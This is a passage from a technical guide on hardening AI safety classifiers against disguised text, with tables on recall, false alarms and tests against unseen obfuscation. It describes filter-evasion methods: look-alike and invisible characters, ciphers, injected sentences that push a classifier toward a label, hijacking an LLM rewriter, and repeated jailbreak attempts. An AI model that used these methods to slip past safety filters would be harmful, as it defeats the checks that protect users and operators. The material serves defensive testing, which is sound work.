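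The table shows results for altered spelling without distractors. The precision figures are calculated from the recall and F1 that Kurita and colleagues report. The "denoiser" is their second model, described below.

| Classifier | Trained on altered spelling | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 61% | 59% |
| BERT | Yes | 70% | 51% |
| Denoiser | No | 64% | 58% |
| Denoiser | Yes | 71% | 52% |

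BERT's recall on unaltered comments was 91%, so training on altered spelling recovered less than a third of the loss. Precision also fell, which means some of the extra recall came from flagging more comments of every kind. The chance that an abusive comment scores higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose only from 91.1% to 92.2%. Training on altered spelling and distractors together also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered comments from 0.685 to 0.653.

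Even these gains may be overestimates, because the altered words in the training and test comments came from the same list. Someone trying to evade the classifier could disguise a word that isn't on the list.

David and colleagues trained their probe for malicious prompts on text with random combinations of typing errors, stray capitals and wrong punctuation. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, recall on messages with errors near the end rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and recall on clean messages stayed at about 97.5%.

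Moving the point where the probe reads worked better still. The effect of a typing error mostly fades within ten tokens, so David and colleagues added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and had the probe read the end of that passage. The system discards the passage before the assistant answers. With this change and retraining, the probe caught 98.7% of the altered malicious messages. The extra passage added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request, or 71 to 135 milliseconds when the processor handled 32 requests at once. Classifiers that already read the whole message have less to gain from this change.

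Tao and colleagues found that training a sentence-comparison model on altered characters helped it handle only altered characters, while training it on a mixture of character, keyboard and word errors also helped it handle missing words. When a tenth of the characters were corrupted, the model kept 52% of its normal score before training on altered characters and 59% after. The study's character-reading model kept 70%.

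Larger models can gain more from training on noisy text. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on noisy film reviews, its accuracy rose by 5% at a noise rate of 10% and by 19% at 30%, and did not fall on clean reviews.

Training on altered text doesn't replace a normaliser. It barely helped BERT against the deliberately chosen misspellings that Pruthi and colleagues used, whereas their word recogniser helped a lot. The classifier in *Baszta* had been trained on leetspeak but still needed the normaliser to undo most of the damage leetspeak caused. The two methods complement each other because the normaliser removes familiar disguises and the training gives the classifier some chance with the rest.

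### A learned denoiser

A spelling corrector has to choose one word, which is a problem for ambiguous words like *duck*. Kurita and colleagues note that *duck* can be a bird or a disguised swear word. A corrector that looks only for misspellings would leave it unchanged because it is a real word.

Their denoiser uses the surrounding words to judge what such a word means, but doesn't send corrected text to the classifier:

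1. A small network reads the letters of each word and produces a vector that represents it.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, adjusts each vector according to the rest of the sentence.
3. During training, the denoiser sees text in which 70% of the words are altered, and learns to predict the originals.
4. In use, it skips the prediction and passes its internal vectors to the classifier, together with standard word vectors.

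The classifier can therefore receive a representation that lies between two possible words. The designer has to know roughly which character changes to expect, but doesn't need a list of the words that people will disguise.

Without training on altered comments, the classifier with the denoiser had slightly higher recall than BERT on altered spelling. After such training, the two had almost equal recall. When the comments contained distractors instead, the classifier with the denoiser had 81% recall, compared with 88% for BERT.

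BERT and the denoiser failed on different comments, so averaging their probabilities helped. After training on both altered spelling and distractors, the averaged models reached 80% recall on comments containing both, compared with 77% for BERT alone and 73% for the denoiser alone. The average also had the highest F1 of the three, so the gain didn't come only from flagging more comments. Averaging requires running two models on every comment.

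### Classifiers that read bytes

A more thorough remedy is to remove the fixed subword vocabulary and have the classifier read bytes directly. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter and two to four for most other characters. When *young* is misspelled as *youneg*, a subword classifier gets two unrelated tokens in place of one, while a byte-level classifier still gets the five original letters in order, with one extra letter among them.

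Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the best-known classifier of this kind. Perspective is the toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that Gong and colleagues, and later Ye and colleagues, tested with misspellings. The new version learns its own groupings of bytes:

1. It converts each byte into a vector.
2. Around each position, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and scores each block for how useful it is there.
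3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the blocks together in those proportions.
4. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer.

Written as a formula, the third step is

representation at position i = sum over block sizes b of [weight of block b at i × vector of block b at i]

Because the weights here change smoothly, training can adjust the groupings to suit the task, whereas an ordinary tokeniser makes an all-or-nothing choice about where to cut a word.

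To test the model on disguised text, Lees and colleagues wrote a table of readable substitutes for every English letter. For example, an *a* could become *4* or *@*, and a vowel could become an asterisk or vanish. They then randomly replaced letters in a large set of English news comments, varying the chance of replacing each letter from 0% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. None of the models had extra training for this test.

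On unaltered comments, the byte-level model performed about as well as the previous Perspective system and two multilingual subword models. It outperformed all three at every level of disguise, though every model got worse as more letters changed.

Lees and colleagues then trained the byte-level model and one of the subword models, mT5-small, on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. They measured how often a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one. The byte-level model returned to its normal level of 86.0%, while the subword model reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its own score on unaltered comments. Reading bytes therefore still helped after both models had trained on altered comments, but the remaining difference was only 1.5 points.

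This test replaced randomly chosen letters throughout each comment. Someone evading a filter would disguise only the words likely to trigger it, so the rest of the comment would stay easy to read and the classifier would have fewer signs of anything unusual. Lees and colleagues say they did not intend the test to represent real attacks.

Reading bytes also doesn't make look-alike characters equivalent. UTF-8 stores Latin *o* as one byte and Cyrillic *о* as two different ones, and a zero-width space adds three more. The bytes for the rest of the word don't change, which is an advantage over subword tokens, but the model still has to learn or guess what the strange bytes stand for. A look-alike table supplies that mapping directly, so a normaliser's simplest rules are still useful for byte-level models.

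The traditional objection to reading bytes directly was that it is slow, because a text has several times as many bytes as subword tokens. Shortening the sequence solved much of this problem. Lees and colleagues built two models, the smaller of which had a median delay of 45 milliseconds in a load test at 1,000 requests a second on one specialised chip. The larger model took about 200 milliseconds in live use with little traffic.

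### What became of byte-level models

Jigsaw deployed the larger model for ten languages in December 2021, but the whole Perspective service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and mentions no problem with byte-level reading. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for researchers. Nobody will be able to repeat the published misspelling tests on the live system after it closes.

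General-purpose byte-level language models have matched subword models in quality, but they aren't widely used. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reported the first byte-level model to match subword models at scale, with up to 8 billion parameters. This model groups bytes into patches, which are longer where the text is more predictable. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, wrote that all leading models still used subword tokens. They suspect this is because researchers usually train byte-level models from scratch and can't keep up with the rapid improvements in how companies train subword models.

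They addressed this by converting a finished subword model, which took less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted 7-billion-parameter model was much better than the original at tasks that depend on individual letters, and competitive on standard tests. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted two smaller models using 125 billion bytes of text, and the models' average scores across eight general tests fell by 2.9 and 2.2 points.

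A developer could convert an existing safety classifier in the same way. But both teams worked on general-purpose models, so the developer would have to check that the converted classifier still judged harmful requests as accurately as before.

Altıntaş and colleagues found that typing errors affected tokenisers with many whole-word tokens more than those that use smaller pieces. A model that already splits *doctor* into parts is less affected when someone types *doctro*. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes adding information about a token's letters to the token's vector. This keeps the existing tokeniser and changes only the model's first layer, so it is easier to adopt than a byte-level design.

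### Counting characters per token

A normaliser can't undo an encoding that its builder didn't expect, but the encoded text still looks strange to a tokeniser. *Broken-Token*, by Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog, uses this as a test. Tokenisers give common strings long tokens, so ordinary English has many characters per token and encoded English has few. The filter computes

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

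and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

In their example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text below 2.92 characters per token for this tokeniser, so it passes the original and flags the enciphered version. It works without identifying the cipher, and it adds almost no computation because the assistant has to tokenise the request anyway.

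Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: the cipher, leetspeak, reversed text, Base64 and binary digits. The filter separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy, using tokenisers from four companies.

Despite this accuracy, the false-positive rate is high enough to matter. Each tokeniser had identical accuracy on four of the five encodings. Since the ordinary prompts were the same in every comparison, this suggests that nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. Half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, so an accuracy of 99.6% would then mean a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, and the range across the four tokenisers would be 0.4% to 1.2%. With a 1% allowance for false alarms, a filter that blocked every flagged request would use two-fifths of the allowance with the best tokeniser and exceed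 it with the worst, before the safety classifier ran.

The test also works only on heavily altered text. Suppose a request has 100 characters in 22 tokens, or 4.5 characters per token. Misspelling one word so that it splits into three tokens instead of one lowers the ratio to 100 / 24 = 4.2, still far above the threshold. The misspelling *youneg* would pass even on its own, at six characters in two tokens, or 3.0. The leetspeak in the experiment replaced every letter in the prompt that had a substitute.

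For requests that mix plain and encoded text, *Broken-Token* suggests measuring a sliding window of about five tokens. This can find a short encoded passage, but any unusual name, product code or chemical formula could also trigger the filter. The paper illustrates the window with one example and gives no false-positive rate for it.

### Who else the count would flag

The thresholds come from English, and other languages use more tokens for the same content. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compares seven tokenisers and reports that a recent one from OpenAI needs 1.3 tokens per English word, while Czech and Polish words take 2.2 to 3.7, depending on the tokeniser. If a Polish word and the space after it average seven characters, Polish text has 1.9 to 3.2 characters per token. A correctly spelt Polish request could therefore fall above or below the threshold.

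Thai is a clearer case. Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser uses 0.37 tokens per character for Thai, which is efficient by the standards of the comparison. But that is still only 2.7 characters per token, just below the threshold of 2.81 that *Broken-Token* gives for Gemma 3, so ordinary Thai would look like encoded English.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) examined 111 languages with one tokeniser and found that the script predicted the token count better than the amount of available text did. Hindi, which has plenty of text, still needed over four times as many tokens as English, so a small number of speakers isn't the main cause of high counts. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the usual tokenisation of some languages is already close to splitting the text into single characters. The count then has little room to fall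 when someone disguises a word, so adjusting the threshold for each language wouldn't always help.

Zychlinski and Kainan saw the same problem with Chinese and Arabic. They suggest a second check with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. This tokeniser often splits a Chinese character into several tokens, none of which is a valid character by itself. If the filter decodes these tokens one at a time and adds up their lengths, the total is greater than the length of the text, whereas for ordinary English the two lengths are equal. The filter can use this difference to recognise other scripts and exempt them, but it then has no test for disguised text in those scripts.

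Ordinary program code is probably a smaller risk than it was, because *Tokka-Bench* finds that recent tokenisers all handle it about equally well, and much better than GPT-2's did. But code often contains keys, hashes and compressed data. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool that prepares software packages for inspection by language models, notes that such random-looking strings split into many short tokens. A programmer who pastes in a log file could easily trigger a sliding-window check.

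Odd spelling is weak evidence of intent, even when a classifier detects it correctly. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes a table of disguises that pairs each risky request with a harmless one of the same form. The harmless requests include a question about why web addresses write a space as *%20*, a query about the delivery of order *A7B3D*, and a question about restaurants typed without spaces. Developers can add pairs like these to the training data to teach the classifier to judge content rather than form.

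The count is therefore more useful for choosing the next step than for blocking requests. A request with a low count could go to a decoder or a slower classifier. Repeating the count after normalisation shows whether the text has become ordinary English or the normaliser has failed to recognise the disguise.

### Letting a language model read the disguise

Current language models can read many disguised spellings without help, so a filter built on one may not need a normaliser. Tao and colleagues found that character errors affected large language models less than they affected sentence-comparison models, and concluded that large language models benefit less from cleaned-up input.

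A model can understand a misspelt request and still respond to it differently. In the tests by David and colleagues, three small models nearly always understood a misspelt request in the same way as the plain one, but a judge model rated their responses as substantially the same in only 76.6% of 594 pairs. In 27 of the 294 pairs with harmful requests, the model refused one version and answered the other. It refused only the plain version in 15 of those pairs and only the misspelt version in 12.

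Most of the changes towards answering came from requests with a typing error in every second word. At that error rate, Llama changed towards answering on 20% of the harmful requests, Gemma on 16% and Qwen3 on 8%. These models are assistants with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, not dedicated filters, and larger models would probably change less often. Still, a filter built on such a model could interpret a misspelt request correctly but classify it differently from the correctly spelt version. A normaliser reduces that risk by correcting the spelling before the model processes the request.

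The judge in this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to assess six pairs, all based on one biosecurity prompt. Developers who use a general model as a filter need a rule for such refusals, and treating them as flags is safer than treating them as approval.

Normalisation also saves money when the filter is a language model, since look-alike characters can more than triple the number of tokens it has to process. Some filters cut short or skip text that exceeds the model's limit, as *CASHEWS* describes for large source files, so the part that would reveal the text as harmful may never reach the model.

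### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

A builder can instead have a language model restore the spelling and pass the result to an existing classifier. The best evidence for this approach is Cooper and colleagues' test on disguised tweets, in which hate-speech classifiers performed almost as well on text restored by GPT-4o-mini as on text restored by people.

Rewriting is slow because the model must regenerate the whole request one token at a time. A guard model such as Llama Guard can classify a request with a single token, while a rewriter needs about 500 steps to reproduce a 500-token request. Even on short music searches, Claude Haiku took about 800 milliseconds.

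The rewriter can also replace the evidence with a fluent guess. In Korean tests by Lee and colleagues, one model wrote *beef* for *seafood*.

A language model may also follow instructions in the text that it is supposed to copy. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a letter, the rewriter might summarise the letter instead of correcting the request. An evader could exploit this by adding an instruction that makes the rewriter produce something harmless. The classifier would then approve text that has little to do with what the assistant receives. A look-alike table can't fail this way because it doesn't interpret the text.

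Builders can limit the damage by having the filter score both the original and the rewritten text and keep the higher score. The filter can also compare the two versions and reject a rewrite that adds or removes whole sentences, or that replaces a word with one spelled quite differently. That check would catch *beef* for *seafood* and a summary in place of a letter, but not *position* for *poison*, which differ by only two letters.

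Rules should still run first. They remove invisible characters and most look-alikes in well under a millisecond, give the same output every time and leave the rewriter less to correct. The filter can then call the rewriter only for requests that still contain unknown words or strange tokens. If that were 5% of requests and each rewrite took 800 milliseconds, the average delay would rise by 40 milliseconds, although those users would wait the full 800. To choose those requests, the builder would need a dictionary check as well as a count of characters per token, because a single misspelt word hardly changes the count.

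## Testing against unseen obfuscation, repeated attempts and false alarms

A builder who has combined rules, a corrector and training on altered text still needs to test the whole filter. Counting how many harmful requests it catches when they are disguised in familiar ways overstates its performance, because the builder wrote the rules with those disguises in mind (the "partly closed loop" that *Baszta* mentions). This test also leaves out harmless requests.

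### A test procedure

A fuller test has five stages:

1. Run unaltered harmful and harmless requests through the filter, with and without the normaliser. This measures what the normaliser costs when nobody is hiding anything.
2. Apply each obfuscation family separately to both the harmful and the harmless requests, lightly and then heavily.
3. Combine families, such as look-alikes with inserted spaces.
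4. Have someone else write families that the designer hasn't seen, and run them only once the normaliser is final.
5. Let a simulated attacker try many versions of each harmful request until one gets through.

The tester should compare filters at the same false-positive rate on unaltered harmless requests, and check that the assistant still understands each altered request.

Testers can use ready-made changes from *perturber* (2026), a service that alters text for robustness tests. It offers 68 changes in 11 families, including a control that returns the text unchanged. One family only adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start or end of a text, and the catalogue lists this family as the most disruptive. A designer who thinks of obfuscation as altered letters could easily leave it out.

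Unfamiliar wording can also lower a classifier's score, so it needs a separate test. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses three test sets: requests from the same sources as the training data, requests from five sources not in the training data, and copies of requests from the first set with leetspeak and typing errors added.

### Disguising harmless requests too

If the tester disguises only the harmful requests, a classifier can get a perfect score by flagging everything that looks odd. To prevent this, *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) altered harmless samples in the same way as toxic ones.

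Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, measured both missed harmful requests and false alarms on a safety classifier, a small language model for Russian and English with no normaliser. They altered 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests in eight ways. One was "wrong keyboard layout", which means typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so that *привет* ("hello") comes out as *ghbdtn*.

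| Version of the requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Alteration used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% | 4.1% | – |
| Lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% | No |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% | No |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% | Yes |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% | Yes |
| Symbols in place of letters | 12.7% | 12.2% | Yes |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% | Yes |
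| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7% | 30.7% | No |

Across the eight alterations, the classifier flagged 13.9% of harmless requests and missed 12.3% of harmful ones. The altered requests came from a smaller set, in which the classifier flagged 5.3% of harmless requests before alteration. That is a fairer baseline than the 1.6% it flagged in a larger set of unaltered harmless requests.

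The table also shows what lower-casing every request would do. Requests in capitals or random capitals would become identical to the lower-case version, so false alarms on both would fall to 3.3% and misses to 4.6%. On unaltered requests, false alarms would fall by two percentage points and misses would rise by half a point. Case folding lowered accuracy in translit's tests, so a builder has to check its effect on each classifier. No normaliser would help with the informal rewrites, because they change the wording.

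Recall alone can be misleading. Oblakov and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, which missed 38% of the harmful requests before they were altered and 16% afterwards. Its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%, which suggests that the model was partly reacting to the odd text. Some of that rise may come from the choice of harmless requests, since the 7% was measured on a larger set than the 24%.

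HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers had trouble reducing false alarms and missed harmful requests at the same time. One extra round of training cut false alarms on wrong-layout text from 26.2% to 22.2%, but raised misses on disguised harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%. Neither six rounds with added data nor one change to the training objective removed this trade-off.

### Families hidden from the designer

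*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a normaliser on unseen changes to text. The test used Laya, a general decision model rather than a harm classifier. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. A company might use it to sort support tickets.

The test applied 81 edits to each of 566 texts written by a language model. Some edits changed characters, and others added sentences that told Laya which option to choose. The results include only texts that Laya had classified correctly before the edit. A character change counted as a successful attack if Laya no longer chose the right answer, and an added sentence did if Laya chose the attacker's option.

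Khan and P divided the edits into build families, which a defence could use, and hidden families, which it could not. Using only the build families, they wrote a sanitiser, which is a normaliser that also deletes suspicious sentences. Before running any hidden test, they froze its code and recorded a digital fingerprint of it so that any later change could be detected. They also wrote an "informed" sanitiser with the hidden families in mind. The table gives attack success against a version of Laya that they fine-tuned.

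| Attack | Used to write the frozen sanitiser | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and labels | Yes | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and irrelevant text | Yes | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| New injected sentences | No | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New Unicode changes | No | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |

The frozen sanitiser was built from a set of injected commands and labels. It cut those by 72%, but new injected sentences by only 27%. It removed only about a third of the losses from new Unicode changes, while the informed sanitiser removed nearly all of those losses.

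The results differed on Unicode changes because the frozen sanitiser covered only the tricks in the build families, deleting zero-width spaces and folding Cyrillic look-alikes. The informed one applied NFKC, deleted every format and control character, and folded Greek as well as Cyrillic look-alikes. Most of these steps follow from Unicode's published standards, so a builder who starts from the standards instead of a list of known tricks could probably get much of the same benefit without knowing what the test contains.

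Neither sanitiser changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unaltered text, though the result for the informed one is uncertain by half a point either way. The sanitisers may still reduce accuracy on real requests, because a language model wrote the test text, which probably contains few typing errors, unusual names or pieces of code.

Khan and P based the frozen sanitiser on only some of the obfuscation families, but they knew all of them when they wrote it, so a test by an outsider would be stricter. It should also include new variants of familiar families, because small differences can greatly affect the results. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on wrong-layout text in which five Russian letters became punctuation marks, as they do on a real keyboard. The test text left those letters unchanged, and the classifier missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers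 made the training text match the test and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%.

False-positive rates also need to be measured on unseen data. Khan and P tested several checks that flag suspicious inputs, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks. On a new task and in other languages, the same thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 8% to 18%. Oblakov and colleagues set aside one test set until their classifier was final, then used it once. The classifier flagged 56% of the safe assistant replies in that set, compared with 4% and 19% in two sets they had used during development. The set contained only 71 safe assistant replies, all from role-play conversations, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

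### Altered characters and injected sentences

The injected sentences in *Antares-Smaug* include a claim that a senior reviewer has already confirmed the label. Every word in that claim is spelt correctly, so a normaliser should leave it unchanged. Testers should therefore score altered characters and injected sentences separately, and judge the normaliser only on the altered characters.

Character changes did the most damage to Laya. The fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space followed every character, and 71% when the text used full-width letters. It lost 57% when every possible letter was replaced with a Cyrillic look-alike, and 5.7% when a tenth of them were replaced. It lost only 2.6% when a mark reversed the direction of the text.

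Character changes that added more tokens generally did more damage. Across 16 changes, the rank correlation between the growth in token count and the share of answers lost was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Invisible characters did more harm than look-alikes at the same rate, which Khan and P had not expected. When they altered 30% of the characters, zero-width spaces eliminated 36.5% of the right answers and Cyrillic look-alikes eliminated 19.7%. Testers with little time can therefore start with the changes that produce the most tokens.

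Unlike the sanitisers, fine-tuning worked better against injected sentences than against altered characters. Training on all four build families cut the success rate of new injected sentences from 33% to 3%, but reduced losses from new Unicode changes by only 3.0 points. Training on character noise alone reduced losses from similar noise by 5.8 points and from new Unicode changes by 3.7 points, but increased losses from added irrelevant text by 6.2 points. The informed sanitiser reduced the Unicode losses by 33.4 points without any training, so normalisation was a much better defence against altered characters.

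### Average and worst case

Robustness tests usually report the average share of disguised inputs that get past the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues' test on film reviews measured the worst case, counting a failure if any permitted edit to a review made the classifier mislabel it. The two measures can differ widely.

Suppose a tester tries five disguises on 100 harmful requests, and each disguise gets a different 20 requests past the filter. The average success rate and the success rate of the best single disguise are both 20%. But an evader who can choose the right disguise for each request gets all 100 through.

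Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have known about this problem for years. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) warns that reporting only the strongest attack in a table can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing the best attack separately for each example. Testers of a normaliser can do the same by keeping the result for each request under each disguise, as well as the totals.

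Recording the smallest change that gets each request through is also useful. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats a failure after a smaller change as more severe, and notes that an average gives no information about the examples easiest to attack. A request that passes after one typing error is a more urgent problem than one that passes only when half its letters are wrong.

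Khan and P measured the gap between the average and worst case using 34 hidden attacks, all of which added sentences or changed the options. For each text, they chose the attack that worked best.

| Version of Laya | One attack at random | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| With frozen sanitiser | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
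| With informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Trained on the build families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on the build families, with informed sanitiser | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

With the frozen sanitiser, attack success averaged 18.3% over all 34 attacks but reached 84.2% for the best one (the table's 18.1% comes from random draws). The sanitiser reduced the success of a single attack by about a fifth, but made almost no difference against an attacker who could choose freely among the attacks. None of the 34 attacks altered only characters, so these figures don't show how often an attacker who could choose among look-alike or invisible characters would get past a normaliser. The informed sanitiser left few losses from Unicode changes, so an attacker would have less to choose from.

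The worst failure a tester finds is only a lower limit on how badly the system can fail, unless the normaliser allows an exhaustive check, as Jones and colleagues' word groups do for single typos.

### An attacker who keeps trying

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They point out that the formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or an attacker learns from earlier attempts.

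The formula overestimates how many requests get through when some have a lower chance than others, and it can underestimate the number when an attacker learns from what almost worked. If half the requests can never get through and the other half have a 2% chance per attempt, the average is still 1%, but only 42% of requests get through within 90 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for differences between requests by giving each one its own chance of success, drawn from a statistical distribution.

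Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, tested a prompt-injection filter against an attacker that could try up to 100 versions of each attack. The filter was GPT-4o-mini with written instructions for deciding what to block. The attacker's changes included look-alike and zero-width characters, leetspeak and inserted spaces.

| How Jawad and colleagues obtained the instructions | Attacks missed, no retries | Attacks missed with retries | Harmless inputs passed |
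|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2, an automatic prompt optimiser | 37% | 80% within 40 attempts | 88% |
| GEPA, another optimiser | 33% | 80% within 100 attempts | 90% |
| Their own method, strictest setting | 2% | At most 7% within 100 attempts | 58% |

If every attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, 90% of attacks would get through within five attempts. In fact, only 80% got through after 40 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder to get past the filter than others. The strictest instructions remained effective against repeated attempts, but they blocked 42% of harmless inputs, which few services could accept.

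A filter whose decisions involve chance can also block a text once and let it through on a second attempt. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an assistant model, 100 times with the same wording. A judge model labelled no answers as harmful when each request got one attempt, but labelled at least one as harmful for half the requests when each got 100. A rule-based normaliser always gives the same output for the same text, and a classifier can too if the builder turns off random sampling. An evader then has to change the text to get a different decision.

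Retries also give the operator more evidence. If a filter catches 80% of disguised attempts, someone who makes ten attempts will almost certainly trigger it at least three times. A harmless user with a 1% chance of a false alarm per request has about one chance in 9,000 of three or more flags in ten requests. An operator could therefore review accounts after several flags. But some harmless users trigger more false alarms than others. A chemist whose ordinary questions trigger the filter 20% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching three flags in ten requests.

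### A million requests

Whether a normaliser is worth having depends on how many people disguise their requests. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 3% are harmful, and 600 of the harmful ones are obfuscated. The normaliser raises recall on those 600 from 30% to 80%, but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%.

| | Without normaliser | With normaliser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
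| Obfuscated harmful requests caught, of 600 | 180 | 480 | +300 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 970,000 | 9,700 | 14,550 | +4,850 |

The normaliser adds about 16 false alarms for each extra harmful request it catches. The builder could instead have left it out and lowered the classifier's threshold until the false positive rate rose by the same half a percentage point. The lower threshold would also catch 300 more harmful requests if it raised recall on the 29,400 undisguised ones by just over one percentage point.

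Several things could change the balance:

- The normaliser may cause far fewer false alarms. If it changes only 3% of harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those because of the change, there are 291 extra false alarms, about one for each extra catch. Careful rules for invisible characters and look-alikes could plausibly achieve this, but an eager spelling corrector probably could not.
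- Obfuscation may be more common. With 6,000 obfuscated requests, the same normaliser would catch 3,000 more, at a cost of 1.6 false alarms each. A filter that catches plain requests reliably gives people a reason to start disguising them, so the number may rise after launch.
- A flag may lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If that check clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the catches, 485 harmless requests and 270 harmful ones remain.
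- The harm may be severe. Sixteen people with a blocked question may be an acceptable price for stopping one request for help with a weapon, but not for stopping one insult.

Blocking a request is less useful when the sender can try again. If the 600 requests come from 60 people who each make ten independent attempts, 89% of them will still get at least one request past a filter with 80% recall. The operator would block 300 more messages but stop only about six or seven people, unless it also acts on repeated flags.

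### What the harmless test set should contain

The tester needs a large random sample of ordinary requests to estimate the overall false-positive rate. Such a sample contains too few unusual texts to show where the normaliser fails, so the tester should add separate test sets for groups whose ordinary writing resembles obfuscation.

| Group | What to include | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names | People, places and brands from many languages | A corrector turns the surname *Bomer* into *bomber* |
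| Dialect | Messages by people who speak it | A corrector turns *finna* ("about to") into *final* |
| Learners' English | Real mistakes by people with different first languages | *Improve my skil* becomes *improve my kill* |
| Code | Programs, log files, keys and file names | Leetspeak reversal turns the code *d1e5* into *dies* |
| Chemistry and medicine | Formulas, doses and drug names | A corrector turns *tricine*, used in laboratories, into *ricin*, a poison |
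| Other scripts | Whole messages, mixed languages, transliteration and emoji | Look-alike folding turns the Russian *сор* ("litter") into *cop* |

Each set should include harmless questions on subjects that also attract harmful ones. Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful requests about drugs with questions about pharmacology, and requests promoting fascism with questions about its history. A normaliser is most likely to cause false alarms on such questions, because the classifier's score may already be close to the threshold.

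The tester should run every text through the classifier with and without the normaliser, and read each one whose classification changes. The normaliser may remove some false alarms while adding others, so their total can stay the same even when there are new errors.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend that native speakers write or check the texts, because translations don't show how people really write. They also calculate that, if the normal error rate is 10%, each group needs about 200 texts for an 80% chance of detecting an error rate ten points higher, and about 800 for a difference of five points.

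With smaller samples, error rates can differ widely between groups by chance. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten groups all had a true error rate of 10%, yet the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 texts per group and 4.6 points with 400. For a safety classifier with a false-positive rate near 1%, a small sample can also hide an above-average rate on one topic. Even if the classifier flags none of 200 chemistry questions, its true false-positive rate on such questions could be as high as 1.5%.

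### Who bears the false alarms

The best-documented case is African American English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. The training data was part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) found a higher false-positive rate for the dialect at every threshold of the toxicity model it examined, so adjusting the threshold would not remove the gap.

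The choice of test texts can exaggerate differences in false-alarm rates between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers compared matching sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences only for some groups. A tester comparing dialects should therefore use messages with the same meaning in each.

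There is less evidence about people learning English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 detectors of AI-written text, which wrongly flagged learners' essays more often. Those detectors look for signs of machine writing, so the result doesn't show that safety classifiers make the same mistake.

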